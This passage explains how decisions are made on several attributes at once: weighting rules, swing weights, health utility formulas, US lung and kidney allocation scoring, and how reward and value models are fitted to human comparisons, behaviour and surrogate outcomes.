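Suppose three options are scored on two attributes: A gets (10, 0), B gets (0, 10) and C gets (4, 4). One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of options that no available option dominates. All three options are on the Pareto front, because switching from any one to another lowers the score on one attribute.

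No weighted sum of these scores selects C, however many weights an engineer tries. If the first attribute has weight w and the second 1 − w, then A scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w) and C scores 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least a half, so A or B always scores at least 5. On a graph, C lies below the straight line from A to B, and a weighted sum can only select points where the front bulges outward.

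Other rules do select it:

| Rule | A (10, 0) | B (0, 10) | C (4, 4) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 4 | A and B tie |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 16 | C |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 4 | C |
| Mean, with a veto on any score below 3 | out | out | 4 | C |

The mean is a sum with equal weights, and it allows full compensation, since a one-point gain on one attribute makes up for a one-point loss on the other, however low the other has fallen. With a product, the lower an attribute already is, the more another must rise to make up for a further loss, and nothing makes up for a zero. The minimum allows no compensation. It also discards information, since it scores (4, 4) and (4, 100) the same. Researchers who train language models have tested several such rules for combining an answer's qualities into one reward.

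A veto rejects any option that falls below a threshold, and another rule ranks the rest. In *Evaluation and Decision Models*, Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues describe how a Belgian engineering student, whom they call Thierry, chose a used sports car in 1993. Thierry compared 14 models on cost, acceleration, pickup in traffic, brakes and road-holding. He first rejected the six with unsatisfactory brakes or road-holding, because a powerful engine is no use in a race if the chassis isn't good enough.

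One of the six was the Toyota Corolla, the cheapest car on the list. It had the worst brakes, scoring 1.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, but in a weighted sum its low price could have made up for them. The eight cars that passed all scored at least 2 on both brakes and road-holding. Thresholds are easy to explain, but they can treat nearly identical options very differently. With a cutoff of 2, a car that scores 1.99 is rejected whatever its other merits, while one that scores 2.00 suffers no penalty. If the threshold is too high, nothing passes. In the example above, a veto at 5 would reject all three options.

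Choosing C can also be wrong. A system that makes the same choice many times could alternate between A and B and average (5, 5), which is better than C's (4, 4) on both attributes. This is a good argument for using a sum when the same people receive all the outcomes and only their totals matter, but a poor one when each outcome goes to a different person or when a zero means a crash.

A sum can also favor balance if the scores are first put through a curve such as the square root. With equal weights, A and B then get about 3.2 each and C gets 2 + 2 = 4, so C wins. The earlier sum failed to find C because it added the scores without this step, so an engineer who wants balanced outcomes can keep the sum and change the curves.

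### Why a weight needs a range

When outcomes are ranked by the product of their scores instead of the sum, changing an attribute's units doesn't affect the order. Switching from meters to centimeters, for example, multiplies every product by 100. But each scale needs a meaningful zero, because moving the zero can change the order. If the scales for A, B and C had started 10 points lower, the scores would be (20, 10), (10, 20) and (14, 14). The products would be 200, 200 and 196, so C would rank last.

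A weighted sum has the opposite weakness. Each weight depends on its attribute's unit, so changing the unit without adjusting the weight can change how the options rank. Shifting a scale by 10 points doesn't affect the ranking, because it changes every option's total by the same amount.

Putting every attribute on a scale from 0 to 1 removes the units, but each weight then depends on the attribute's range. In the additive formula, the weight λᵢ is the value of going from the worst level of attribute i to the best. If those levels change, the same weight represents a different judgment.

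If Thierry's cars are scored only on cost and brakes, with invented weights of 0.5 each, the full range of costs counts as much as the full range of brake scores. Estimated costs over four years ran from €13,841 to €21,334, a range of €7,493, and brake scores ran from 1.33 to 2.66, so one point of braking is worth about €5,630. The Peugeot 309 16V's brakes were 0.33 points better than the Alfa 33's, a difference worth about €1,860, but the Peugeot cost €2,202 more, so the Alfa scores higher overall.

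If we remove the six rejected cars and rescale, costs among the remaining eight span €5,999 and brake scores span only 0.66 points. With weights of 0.5 each, a point of braking is now worth about €9,090 and the Peugeot's better brakes are worth about €3,000. The Peugeot therefore wins, even though neither car changed and nobody reconsidered how much good brakes matter. Keeping the original exchange rate would require weights of about 0.62 for cost and 0.38 for brakes.

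The British government's guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, calls for *swing weighting*, in which a weight reflects both the importance of a criterion and the gap between the best and worst options on it. Weights in a feed formula also need to account for this gap, even though the probabilities they multiply all lie between 0 and 1. If the predicted probability of a click ranges from 0 to 0.5 across posts and that of a share only from 0 to 0.01, equal weights let clicks move the score fifty times as far as shares.

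## How are people's judgments turned into weights?

Asking people how important each attribute is gives answers that are hard to turn into weights, because an attribute's weight should depend on how much the options differ on it. In swing weighting, people instead judge the importance of a specific improvement in each attribute, from the worst level on offer to the best.

### Swing weighting

Suppose Ana is looking for a flat. Those on the market cost €900 to €1,500 a month, lie 15 to 60 minutes from her office and have 30 to 60 square meters of floor space. An analyst would take her through four steps:

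1. Ana imagines a flat that is worst on everything: €1,500, 60 minutes and 30 square meters.
2. She picks the one attribute she would most like to move from worst to best. She chooses the commute, and that swing gets 100 points.
3. She rates the other swings against it. Cutting the rent to €900 is worth 80 points to her, and doubling the floor space is worth 20.
4. The analyst divides each number by the total of 200, which gives weights of 0.5 for the commute, 0.4 for rent and 0.1 for space.

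If each attribute is scored linearly, a 45-square-meter flat that costs €1,200 and is 30 minutes away scores 0.58.

People can easily assign points without seeing what they imply, so the analyst then restates the weights as exchange rates. Saving 45 minutes is worth 0.5 and saving €600 a month is worth 0.4, so saving one minute is worth about €17 a month. If Ana would not pay €170 a month to live ten minutes closer, she should change her points.

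As with Thierry's cars, the weights must change when the range changes. If the only flats left are within 30 minutes, the commute swing shrinks from 45 minutes to 15 and should get a third of its old points. The weights become 0.25 for the commute, 0.6 for rent and 0.15 for space.

In practice, people adjust their weights too little when the range changes. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber showed this in 1993 for people who rate importance directly. Gregory Fischer compared methods in 1995 and found that swing weights respond to the range better than direct ratings do. Explicit tradeoffs, such as how much rent Ana would pay to save ten minutes, respond better still.

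The weights also depend on how the analyst divides up the attributes. Weber and colleagues found in 1988 that splitting an attribute into parts tends to raise its total weight. Ana might give more weight to "rent", "heating" and "fees" together than to "monthly cost". The analyst can ask her about both the whole and the parts, and have her reconcile the answers.

### The standard gamble

Swing weights describe choices between outcomes that are sure to happen. When the outcomes are risky, analysts can use the *standard gamble*, an interview that looks for the indifference point von Neumann and Morgenstern used to define utility. Ana compares a flat that has the best commute and is worst on everything else with a gamble. With probability p, the gamble gives her a flat that is best on every attribute. Otherwise, it gives her one that is worst on every attribute. The interviewer changes p until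 she finds the two options equally good.

If that happens at 0.6, then 0.6 is the constant k for the commute in Keeney's multiplicative formula. Suppose the same question gives 0.5 for rent and 0.2 for space. The three constants then add up to 1.3, which is more than 1, so the interaction constant K is negative and the attributes partly substitute for one another. Swing weights can't be used to detect this, because the analyst always scales them to add up to 1.

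The main weakness is that people put extra value on certainty. Many demand a very high p before they will give up a sure outcome, which makes its utility look too high. In 1986, Mark McCord and Richard de Neufville proposed fixing this by replacing the sure outcome with another gamble, so that both options involve chance.

### Pairwise ratings

The mathematician Thomas Saaty developed the *analytic hierarchy process* in the 1970s. It asks people to compare attributes two at a time and say how much more important one is, from 1 for equal to 9 for extremely more important. Suppose Ana rates the commute 2 against rent and 5 against space, and rent 3 against space. The analyst enters these ratings in a table and fills in the reverse comparisons with fractions:

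| | Commute | Rent | Space | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commute | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.15 | 0.58 |
| Rent | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 0.31 |
| Space | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.11 |

The geometric mean here is the cube root of the product of a row's three ratings. Dividing it by the sum of the three means gives the weight. (Saaty's own method uses the table's principal eigenvector, which gives the same weights when there are three attributes.)

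The table can also be used to check whether Ana's judgments are consistent. If the commute counts twice as much as rent, and rent three times as much as space, the commute should count six times as much as space, but Ana said five. Saaty's consistency ratio compares such mismatches with those in tables filled in at random. His rule of thumb accepts a ratio of up to 0.1, and Ana's is about 0.003.

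People can answer consistently even when the question is poor. "How much more important is the commute than space?" mentions no range, so it has the same problem as a direct rating. Valerie Belton and Tony Gear found another problem in 1983. When people also use the method to score the options, adding a copy of one option can reverse the order of two others, because the scores on each attribute are shares of a fixed total. They suggested dividing by the highest score instead of the total.

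### When equal weights are good enough

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that precise weights often add little. His method was to choose attributes that matter, score each so that higher is better, rescale the scores to the same spread, and add them up.

In one of his examples, judges predicted the grades of graduate students, and their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Weights fitted to one sample of students and tested on another reached 0.57, and equal weights reached 0.60. Fitted weights reflect chance patterns in the sample, especially a small one, and equal weights avoid this because they aren't fitted to it.

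Equal weights also do well because attributes often rise and fall together. Suppose the right weights on two attributes are 0.8 and 0.2, and someone uses equal weights instead. If the attributes have a correlation of 0.5, the totals from the two sets of weights have a correlation of 0.94, so they rank most options alike. If the attributes have a correlation of −0.5, the totals have a correlation of only 0.69.

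That second case is common in real decisions. After someone discards every flat that is worse than another in all respects, the remaining flats tend to be cheap and remote or expensive and central, and the choice between them depends on the weights. Equal weights also fail when nobody knows whether more of an attribute is good or bad, or when there is enough data to fit the weights reliably. In Dawes's example of telling neurotic from psychotic patients by their scores on a personality test, fitted weights reached 0.46 and equal weights 0.34.

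Dawes could compare methods because each example had a right answer, such as a student's later grades, but nobody can look up the correct value of a flat or of a year in poor health.

### A single number for health

The Health Utilities Index Mark 3 turns a description of someone's health into one number. It covers vision, hearing, speech, walking, use of the hands, emotion, cognition and pain. Each has five or six levels, which gives 972,000 possible states of health. Researchers have used the index in hundreds of clinical studies and in large population surveys, according to *A cross-sectional study of health-related quality of life deficits*.

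The scores come from the public rather than from patients or doctors. As *Cross-sectional validation of the PROMIS-Preference scoring system* explains, adults in Hamilton, Ontario, answered standard gambles about states of health. David Feeny and colleagues published the resulting formula in 2002:

u = 1.371 × (b₁ × b₂ × … × b₈) − 0.371

Each b is 1 if the person has no problem with that attribute and smaller if they do. Perfect health therefore scores 1, and being dead is set at 0. Severe pain that prevents most activities has a b of 0.55, so someone with only that problem scores 0.38. Being so unhappy that life seems not worthwhile has a b of 0.46, so someone with only that problem scores 0.26.

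A person with both problems scores −0.02. If the two losses were added, the score would be −0.36. In the multiplicative formula, a second serious problem lowers the score less than it would for an otherwise healthy person.

The state that is worst on all eight attributes scores −0.36 under the formula, which is worse than being dead. For such states, the interviewer has to offer death as the sure outcome and put the state in the gamble. A score of −0.36 means that a person is indifferent between certain death and a gamble with a 26% chance of perfect health and a 74% chance of the worst state.

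Feeny and colleagues tested the formula on 73 states that a separate group of Hamilton residents had valued directly. The agreement between the formula's values and the residents' was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the formula reproduces the average judgment of people in Hamilton, but people elsewhere may judge differently. Noto, Shiroiwa and colleagues (2020) built a separate formula for Japan in *Development of a multiplicative, multi-attribute utility function and eight single-attribute utility functions*.

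Small differences in these scores can matter. *The construct validity of the health utilities index mark 3*, which used the index to study lung transplantation, treats a change of 0.03 as clinically important.

### Who gets a donated lung

In 2024, US hospitals added 3,710 people to the waiting list for lungs and transplanted 3,340 lungs from deceased donors, according to *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for who is offered lungs first. Until March 2023, it sorted patients into groups, partly by distance and blood type, and compared their medical need only within a group. As Miller and Alcorn (2021) explain in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, a very sick patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could not move ahead of a healthier one at 249 miles whose blood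 type matched the donor's exactly.

The *lung composite allocation score* replaced the groups. It is a weighted sum, in which each attribute gets a rating from 0 to 100% and the rating multiplies a weight. HRSA's *Guide to calculating lung composite allocation score*, from the federal agency that oversees the network, gives the weights in force since May 7, 2026:

| Attribute | Weight in 2023 | Weight since May 2026 | Who gets more points |
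|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 25 | 23.61 | Patients with fewer expected days of life in the next year without a transplant |
| Survival after transplant | 25 | 23.61 | Patients with more expected days of life in the five years after a transplant |
| Age | 20 | 18.89 | Patients who joined the list before turning 18 |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.72 | Patients with fewer compatible donors |
| Antibodies | 5 | 4.72 | Patients whose immune systems would attack more donors' organs |
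| Height | 5 | 4.72 | Patients whose size fits fewer donors |
| Past donation | 5 | 4.72 | Patients who once gave an organ while alive |
| Distance | 10 | 15 | Patients in hospitals closer to the donor |

One of HRSA's examples is a 69-year-old who once donated an organ and is 260 nautical miles from the current donor. This patient can expect to live 200 of the next 365 days without a transplant, and 1,270 of the 1,826 days after one. The total score is 40.7, including 16.4 points for survival after the transplant, 12.9 for distance and 3.2 for urgency.

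The urgency points are so low because their scale is a steep curve. If d is the expected number of days without a transplant, the rating is

(25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

Cutting the expected days from 30 to 20 adds 1.7 points, while cutting them from 300 to 290 adds 0.16. Miller and Alcorn explain that one lost day is a quarter of the remaining time for someone who can wait four days, but only a hundredth for someone who can wait a hundred.

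Points rise linearly with expected survival after the transplant, so the other weights can be expressed in years of survival. Joining the list before 18 earns as many points as four more years of expected survival, and having donated an organ earns as many as one more year.

#### How the network chose the weights

The committee in charge first had researchers work out the weights implied by the old rules. For adult donors, distance made up 81% of the implied score and medical priority only 10%.

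Next, the network ran an analytic hierarchy exercise, open to the public, with 196 participants. They generally favored children, survival before and after the transplant, and patients who are hard to match. Distance ranked low, except among people who worked for the organizations that collect organs. Most participants thought urgency and survival after the transplant should count equally, but the old medical score gave urgency twice the weight.

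The committee then simulated the effects of various weights. Under the old rules, the model predicted 435 deaths on the waiting list. With distance weighted at 10%, it predicted 260 deaths if urgency and survival after the transplant had equal weights, and 231 if urgency counted twice as much. The committee still chose equal weights, because they gave the best combined survival before and after the transplant. Simulations also showed that raising the weight for children above 20% would hardly change how many of them got lungs. The survey narrowed the range of weights, and the committee relied heavily on the simulations to choose the final ones.

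#### What happened after 2023

*Lung Continuous Distribution One Year Monitoring Report* (Weiss and Hawkins, 2024) compared the year before the change with the year after. Per 100 patient-years on the waiting list, transplants rose from 281 to 327, and the number of people who died or became too sick for surgery fell from 24 to 17. OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* found no change in survival six months after transplant.

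These results are encouraging, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the new score from those of other changes in the same period. The simulations had correctly predicted fewer deaths on the waiting list, but also a slightly lower transplant rate.

Within months, the score also led to fewer transplants for patients with blood type O, who can accept only type O lungs but compete for them with patients of every blood type. The network changed the points for blood type in September 2023, and the transplant rate for type O patients returned to about its earlier level. At a 2025 OPTN meeting, members of the lung committee raised a concern about patients with diseases of the lung's blood vessels, who were more likely than others to die or become too sick for a transplant while waiting, even after reviewers had granted them extra points. The formula may be underestimating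 how urgent their cases are.

The latest weights address a different problem. In October 2025, HRSA reported that more lungs were going to patients out of the ranked order, a rise that coincided with the new score. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) describes the emergency change that the network's board approved that November. The board wanted lungs to travel less, so that they would be easier to place and fewer would be given out of order. It raised the weight on distance from 10 to 15, reduced the others in proportion, and replaced the curves that convert miles into points.

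The new curve matters more than the new weight. Under the old formula, a patient lost about 1.3 points for being 1,000 nautical miles from the donor instead of 400, the same as for 92 fewer days of expected survival after the transplant. The patient now loses 9 points, equivalent to 696 days.

Many patients and doctors objected in public comments on OPTN's update. Several said the lung committee had unanimously opposed the change. The directors of a Florida transplant program argued that it would hurt older patients with scarred lungs, who may depend on distant donors. The change expires after twelve months unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it.

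### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Some people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but isn't compatible. A *kidney exchange* lets such pairs swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Often several sets tie for the most. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tested whether the public's judgments could be used to choose among them.

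The researchers first asked 100 people online which facts about patients should and shouldn't count. Age was the most common answer for what should count, with 80 mentions, though the instructions had used it as an example. Health-related behavior got 53 mentions and general health got 44. The researchers kept these three because the next most common answer, having dependents, got only 18.

The researchers gave each attribute two levels. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. This makes eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people saw every pair and chose who should get a kidney, making 8,092 choices in all. The researchers then fitted a score to each kind of patient. Only the ratio between two scores matters. A patient with four times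 another's score should win about 80% of the votes between them.

| Age | Drinking | Other health | Share of comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Past cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | Healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | Past cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Past cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
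| 70 | Heavy | Healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | Past cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

The algorithm first finds the largest number of patients it can match, ignoring the scores. It then chooses the set of matches with the highest total score among those that include that many patients. The scores therefore never reduce the number of transplants in that round.

Freedman and colleagues ran 20 simulations of five years each. The ordinary algorithm and the new one both matched about 62% of pairs overall. The ordinary algorithm matched every kind of patient at about that rate, while the new one matched the top kind nearly twice as often as the bottom kind. The two algorithms' results differed almost only for hard-to-match pairs, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

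The researchers also replaced the scores with nearly equal ones, from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order. The results barely changed, as Dawes might have expected, but this was partly because the scores were used only to break ties. If the fitted scores could also decide how many people to save, one patient of the top kind would outweigh seven others, one of each remaining kind, whose scores add up to 0.48. Nobody in the survey had made that judgment, because they had only chosen between one patient and another. A lopsided vote showed that people agreed on who should come first, but it didn't measure how much more they thought that patient's life was worth.

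Freedman and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and don't recommend using these scores in a real exchange. Real use would require more than two ages, medical advice for the people making the judgments, and input from patients, donors and surgeons.

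## How is a value model learned from comparisons, behaviour and later outcomes?

The kidney study could fit a separate score to each kind of patient because there were only eight kinds. A model that scores chatbot answers or videos has to score ones nobody has compared. Engineers fit such models to choices people make when asked, to what people do unprompted, or to results that arrive much later. None of these measures value directly, so each method needs an assumption that links its data to value. If that assumption is wrong, more data of the same kind won't correct the scores.

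### Scores from comparisons

The usual assumption for comparisons comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Each option has a hidden score r, and the chance that someone prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = r(A) − r(B)

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding a constant to every score leaves these gaps unchanged. With chatbots, people compare answers to the same prompt, so a different constant could be added for each prompt without changing the predicted preferences. A score of 5 for a poem and 3 for a proof therefore doesn't show that the poem is better.

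To fit the scores, engineers minimize a loss, a number that is large when the model's predictions are bad. For each comparison, it is

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

When the model scores A one point above B, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Training changes the scores more in the second case. If 73 of 100 raters pick A, the average loss is lowest when A scores about one point above B. If all 100 pick A, widening the gap always lowers the loss, so the scores could drift apart forever. Lambert notes that engineers usually go through the comparisons only once, to avoid overfitting.

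A reward model for chatbots typically starts as an ordinary language model. As the network reads a prompt and an answer, it computes a long list of numbers at each word, normally to predict the next word. Engineers add a small layer that takes the list at the end of the answer, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. They score the chosen and the rejected answer with the same network, calculate the loss from the gap between the two scores, and adjust the network to reduce the loss. The score is a weighted sum, as at Instagram, but the attributes are internal numbers without names, and the weights are learned in training instead of chosen by people.

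Ranking several answers at once produces more comparisons for the same amount of reading. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and nine answers make 36 pairs. Because these pairs overlap heavily, OpenAI averaged the loss over each prompt's pairs to keep prompts with more answers from dominating the training.

Raters often report how much better one answer is than another. Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes an eight-point scale without ties that Anthropic used for early versions of its chatbot Claude. Almost everyone then discards the strength of the preference and keeps only which answer the rater preferred. Meta tried using the strength in Llama 2, by requiring a wider gap between the two answers' scores when the preference was strong, but dropped the idea in Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as the amount of data grew.

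### How often reward models agree with people

Many tests of reward models have a factually right answer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) presents a fairly small model that picked the right answer 96.0% of the time on RM-Bench, which tests whether attractive formatting leads a model to prefer a wrong answer, and 83.4% of the time on JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, math and code. It scored 86.5% on RewardBench 2, where guessing gets about 25%. *Skill-RM* (2026), a system built around a larger language model, scored 91.5%, 82.1% and 85.0% on the same three tests.

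Predicting what people like is harder. The best Skywork model scored 79.8% on PPE Preference, which records the choices of people using a public site for comparing chatbots. Researchers have since tested models on choices by other groups, including *DualEval* (2026), *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026). Guessing would get 50% on the first four tests in this table:

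| Whose choices | How often the models agreed |
|---|---|
| Users of a chatbot comparison site (PPE Preference) | 79.8% for the best Skywork model, 59–68% for earlier models |
| Site users by subject, ties left out (*DualEval*) | 72–88% for a proprietary model, 57–71% for a public one |
| Experts comparing long research reports | 66% |
| People judging answers from educational apps (*Multi-Head ProbeRM*) | 64% for the new model, 57% for the best standard reward model |
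| Individual users with their own preferences (*Personalized RewardBench*) | No model above 76% in any subject |

Some of the shortfall comes from people disagreeing with each other. In the study of research reports, three experts judged each pair, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The researchers call this a practical upper bound for a model trained on the experts' choices, and conclude that their 66% is close to it.

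The limit on a model's accuracy is probably higher than the rate at which experts agree with each other. Suppose that in every pair, 83% of experts favor the same report. Two experts picked at random would then agree about 72% of the time, but a model that always chose the report the majority favors would match a random expert 83% of the time. The model's rate is higher because its choices never depart from the majority's, while each expert's sometimes do.

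Cleaner data helped the Skywork team more than additional data. Adding 12 million unchecked comparisons brought no improvement, while a model trained on just 290,000 checked ones beat the best earlier open model, which had almost nine times as many parameters. In the largest stage, the team kept comparisons whose recorded winner matched the prediction of a model trained on human-verified choices. The version that scored 79.8% also learned from some of the discarded comparisons, with the winner and loser swapped. Swapping them makes sense if the original labels were mistakes, and language models had produced many of those labels, but this kind of filter can't distinguish a mistake from an unusual preference.

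A model can also pick the right answer for a bad reason. *Generative reward models* write a critique before choosing between two answers, so even a model that writes a poor critique can be right half the time by chance. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained one to cover the points that human critics raised. Among its correct choices, 17% came with a critique that shared at most half of the human critic's main arguments. When the model was trained without a reward for good critiques, the share was 26%.

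Engineers want a reward model that trains good chatbots, and its agreement with people is a proxy for that. *UXBench Pro* (2026) cites earlier work across 49 kinds of task that found only a weak correlation between a reward model's accuracy on pairs and the quality of the chatbots trained with it.

### Inferring goals from behavior

People reveal preferences through what they do, without being asked. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to recover a reward function from that behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for it in 2000. The simplest version assumes that the person acts optimally and searches for rewards under which no other policy would have done better.

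Many reward functions make the observed behavior optimal. If every reward is zero, for example, all behavior is optimal, so the data can't rule out that reward function. Ng and Russell therefore favored rewards that make the observed actions clearly better than the alternatives.

Real people also make mistakes. A common way to account for this is to assume that they choose each action with probability proportional to e^(β × value), so that they choose better actions more often, where β measures how careful they are. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with a gap of β times the difference in value. Their behavior reveals only that product, so a careless person with strong preferences can look exactly like a careful person with weak ones.

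Systematic mistakes are harder to deal with. Suppose Ben drives to work along the coast every morning, although the highway is ten minutes faster. He may love the view. He may want to save time and wrongly believe that the coast road is quicker. Or he may have started driving that way before the highway opened and never reconsidered. Observing the same drive a thousand more times wouldn't show which explanation is right, yet they call for different help. A navigation app that sends Ben down the highway helps him if he wants to save time, but makes his morning worse if he loves the view.

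In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that this problem is general. Any reward function can explain any behavior, given a suitable theory of the person's errors. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the true one, such as that Ben is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what he does, or that he wants the opposite and gets every decision wrong. Researchers have to add assumptions about which errors people make, or use another kind of evidence, such as Ben's answers when asked what he wants.

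Explicit ratings have the same weakness when raters misjudge what they see. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching videos sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. Their approval is equally consistent with wanting a grasp but misjudging the video and with wanting the hand in front of the ball.

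Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to model what the evaluator believes. They assume that a person scores an event by multiplying each attribute's weight by how strongly the person believes the attribute is present, then adding the results. If researchers know that the evaluator believed grasping took place, they can attribute the approval to grasping and infer the weights.

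The weights may still be ambiguous. If every apparent grasp in the videos also looks fast, we can't tell from the ratings whether evaluators like grasping or speed. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of attributes that can occur. Their work is theoretical, and they concede that nobody can write down a person's beliefs exactly. They suggest looking for a good enough substitute in the internal representations of large AI models.

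### Starting from one trusted signal

The Twitter study, *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* by Smitha Milli, Luca Belli and Moritz Hardt, treats "the user values this" as a hidden yes-or-no variable. It narrows the possible explanations by assuming that one behavior, the *anchor*, always means no. The anchor is a click on a notification's "See less often" button.

Suppose, for example, that people click "See less often" on 4% of the notifications they don't value and on none of those they do. Among notifications that led to a retweet, the rate is 0.2%. That is a twentieth of 4%, so 5% of these notifications were unwanted and 95% were valued. If the rate after a link click is 1%, 25% were unwanted and 75% were valued. Because the anchor marks a fixed share of the unwanted notifications, the researchers can estimate how many there are in any group.

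The calculation fails if another behavior affects how often people press the button. On Twitter, people often opened a notification to see what it was before they asked to see fewer. Opening it therefore went along with "See less often", and the first version of the model took this as a sign that people dislike what they open. The researchers corrected it by letting the rate of "See less often" depend on whether the user had opened the notification:

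| Behavior | Chance of value, first version | Chance of value, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watched the video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replied | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Liked | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweeted | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Stayed more than 20 seconds | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Quoted the tweet | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The starting point was 0.5, so in the first version even a click or a long look counted against a notification. The corrected model can also use combinations that a plain weighted sum would miss. For example, a long session in the app is strong evidence of value (0.91) if the user entered through the notification on their phone's home screen, but weaker evidence (0.64) if they were already in the app.

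These results are plausible, but the researchers tested them mainly for plausibility. They changed the model until the order made sense and didn't compare it with a survey of what users valued, though they recommend doing so. They also assumed that notifications sent at random had no value. The score of 1.00 for quoting means that practically nobody who quoted a tweet clicked "See less often". People who quote a tweet to mock it may not want to see fewer such tweets, and with that click as the anchor, their mockery would count as value.

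Choosing an anchor requires a judgment about what value means. Milli and colleagues decided against using likes as the anchor, because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

### Predicting slow outcomes from quick ones

Some outcomes matter more than anything people click or say, but arrive too late to train on. A *surrogate* is an early measurement used in place of a slow outcome, as when a drug trial measures blood pressure instead of waiting to count strokes.

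In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues combine several surrogates, or early measurements, into one number. They use older data that contains both the surrogates and the eventual outcome to fit a formula that predicts the outcome. In a new experiment, they apply the formula to each person's surrogates alone and compare the average prediction for people who got the treatment with the average for people who didn't. The formula has the form of a value model, with weights that reflect how well each surrogate predicts the outcome.

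In a test on a job training program in California, employment in the first year and a half was enough to estimate the program's effect on employment over nine years.

The method's two main assumptions are that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogates, and that the surrogates predict the outcome as well in the new experiment as in the old data. Suppose a platform finds that each extra save goes with a 2-percentage-point higher chance that a user will still be active in a year. If it then makes the save button bigger and the average user saves one more post, the formula predicts a 2-point gain. But if the old pattern arose because enthusiastic users save more, the bigger button has increased saves without increasing enthusiasm, and the predicted gain may not appear.

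In medicine, for example, heart attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors in the 1980s gave them drugs that suppress such beats. The drugs did suppress them, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 given a placebo. The drugs evidently harmed patients in some way that the count of irregular beats didn't measure.

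Adding surrogates can close such gaps if they cover the missing pathways. Researchers can also wait for the slow results of a few experiments and compare them with the predictions. This check is most valuable when a system trains on the surrogate, because training reinforces anything that raises the surrogate, including changes that don't improve the outcome. Someone must still choose the slow outcome, and it is easier to record whether people are still active after a year than whether they are glad to have used the app.

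### Whose judgments does the model fit?

The Bradley–Terry formula gives each answer one score, as if all raters had the same preferences and differed only by chance. Suppose that 51 of 100 raters slightly prefer answer A and 49 strongly prefer answer B. If each rater picks the answer they prefer, the fitted model scores A higher by 0.04, and a system that always gives the top-scoring answer will give everyone A. If A is worth one extra point to each person in the majority and B is worth ten extra points to each person in the minority, giving everyone A gains the majority 51 points in total and loses the minority 490. The comparisons don't record how strongly each rater preferred an answer, so they would look the same if all 100 raters had found the answers almost equally good and picked nearly at random.

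In the example, people always pick the answer they prefer. If raters are instead less consistent when they care less, the votes carry some information about how much they care. Suppose each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with a gap of 0.5 in the majority and 3 in the minority. About 38% of the majority then picks B by chance, while only 5% of the minority picks A, so B wins by about 66 votes to 34. The votes reveal less about differences between very strong preferences, because someone with a gap of 3 already picks B 95% of the time and would vote much the same way if they cared ten times as much.

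#### Pooled comparisons as an election

When there are more than two answers, a single model fitted to everyone's comparisons ranks them by a voting rule called the *Borda count*, provided the data covers all pairs equally and the model is flexible enough. An answer's Borda count is its average share of the votes against each of the other answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved this result in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2024).

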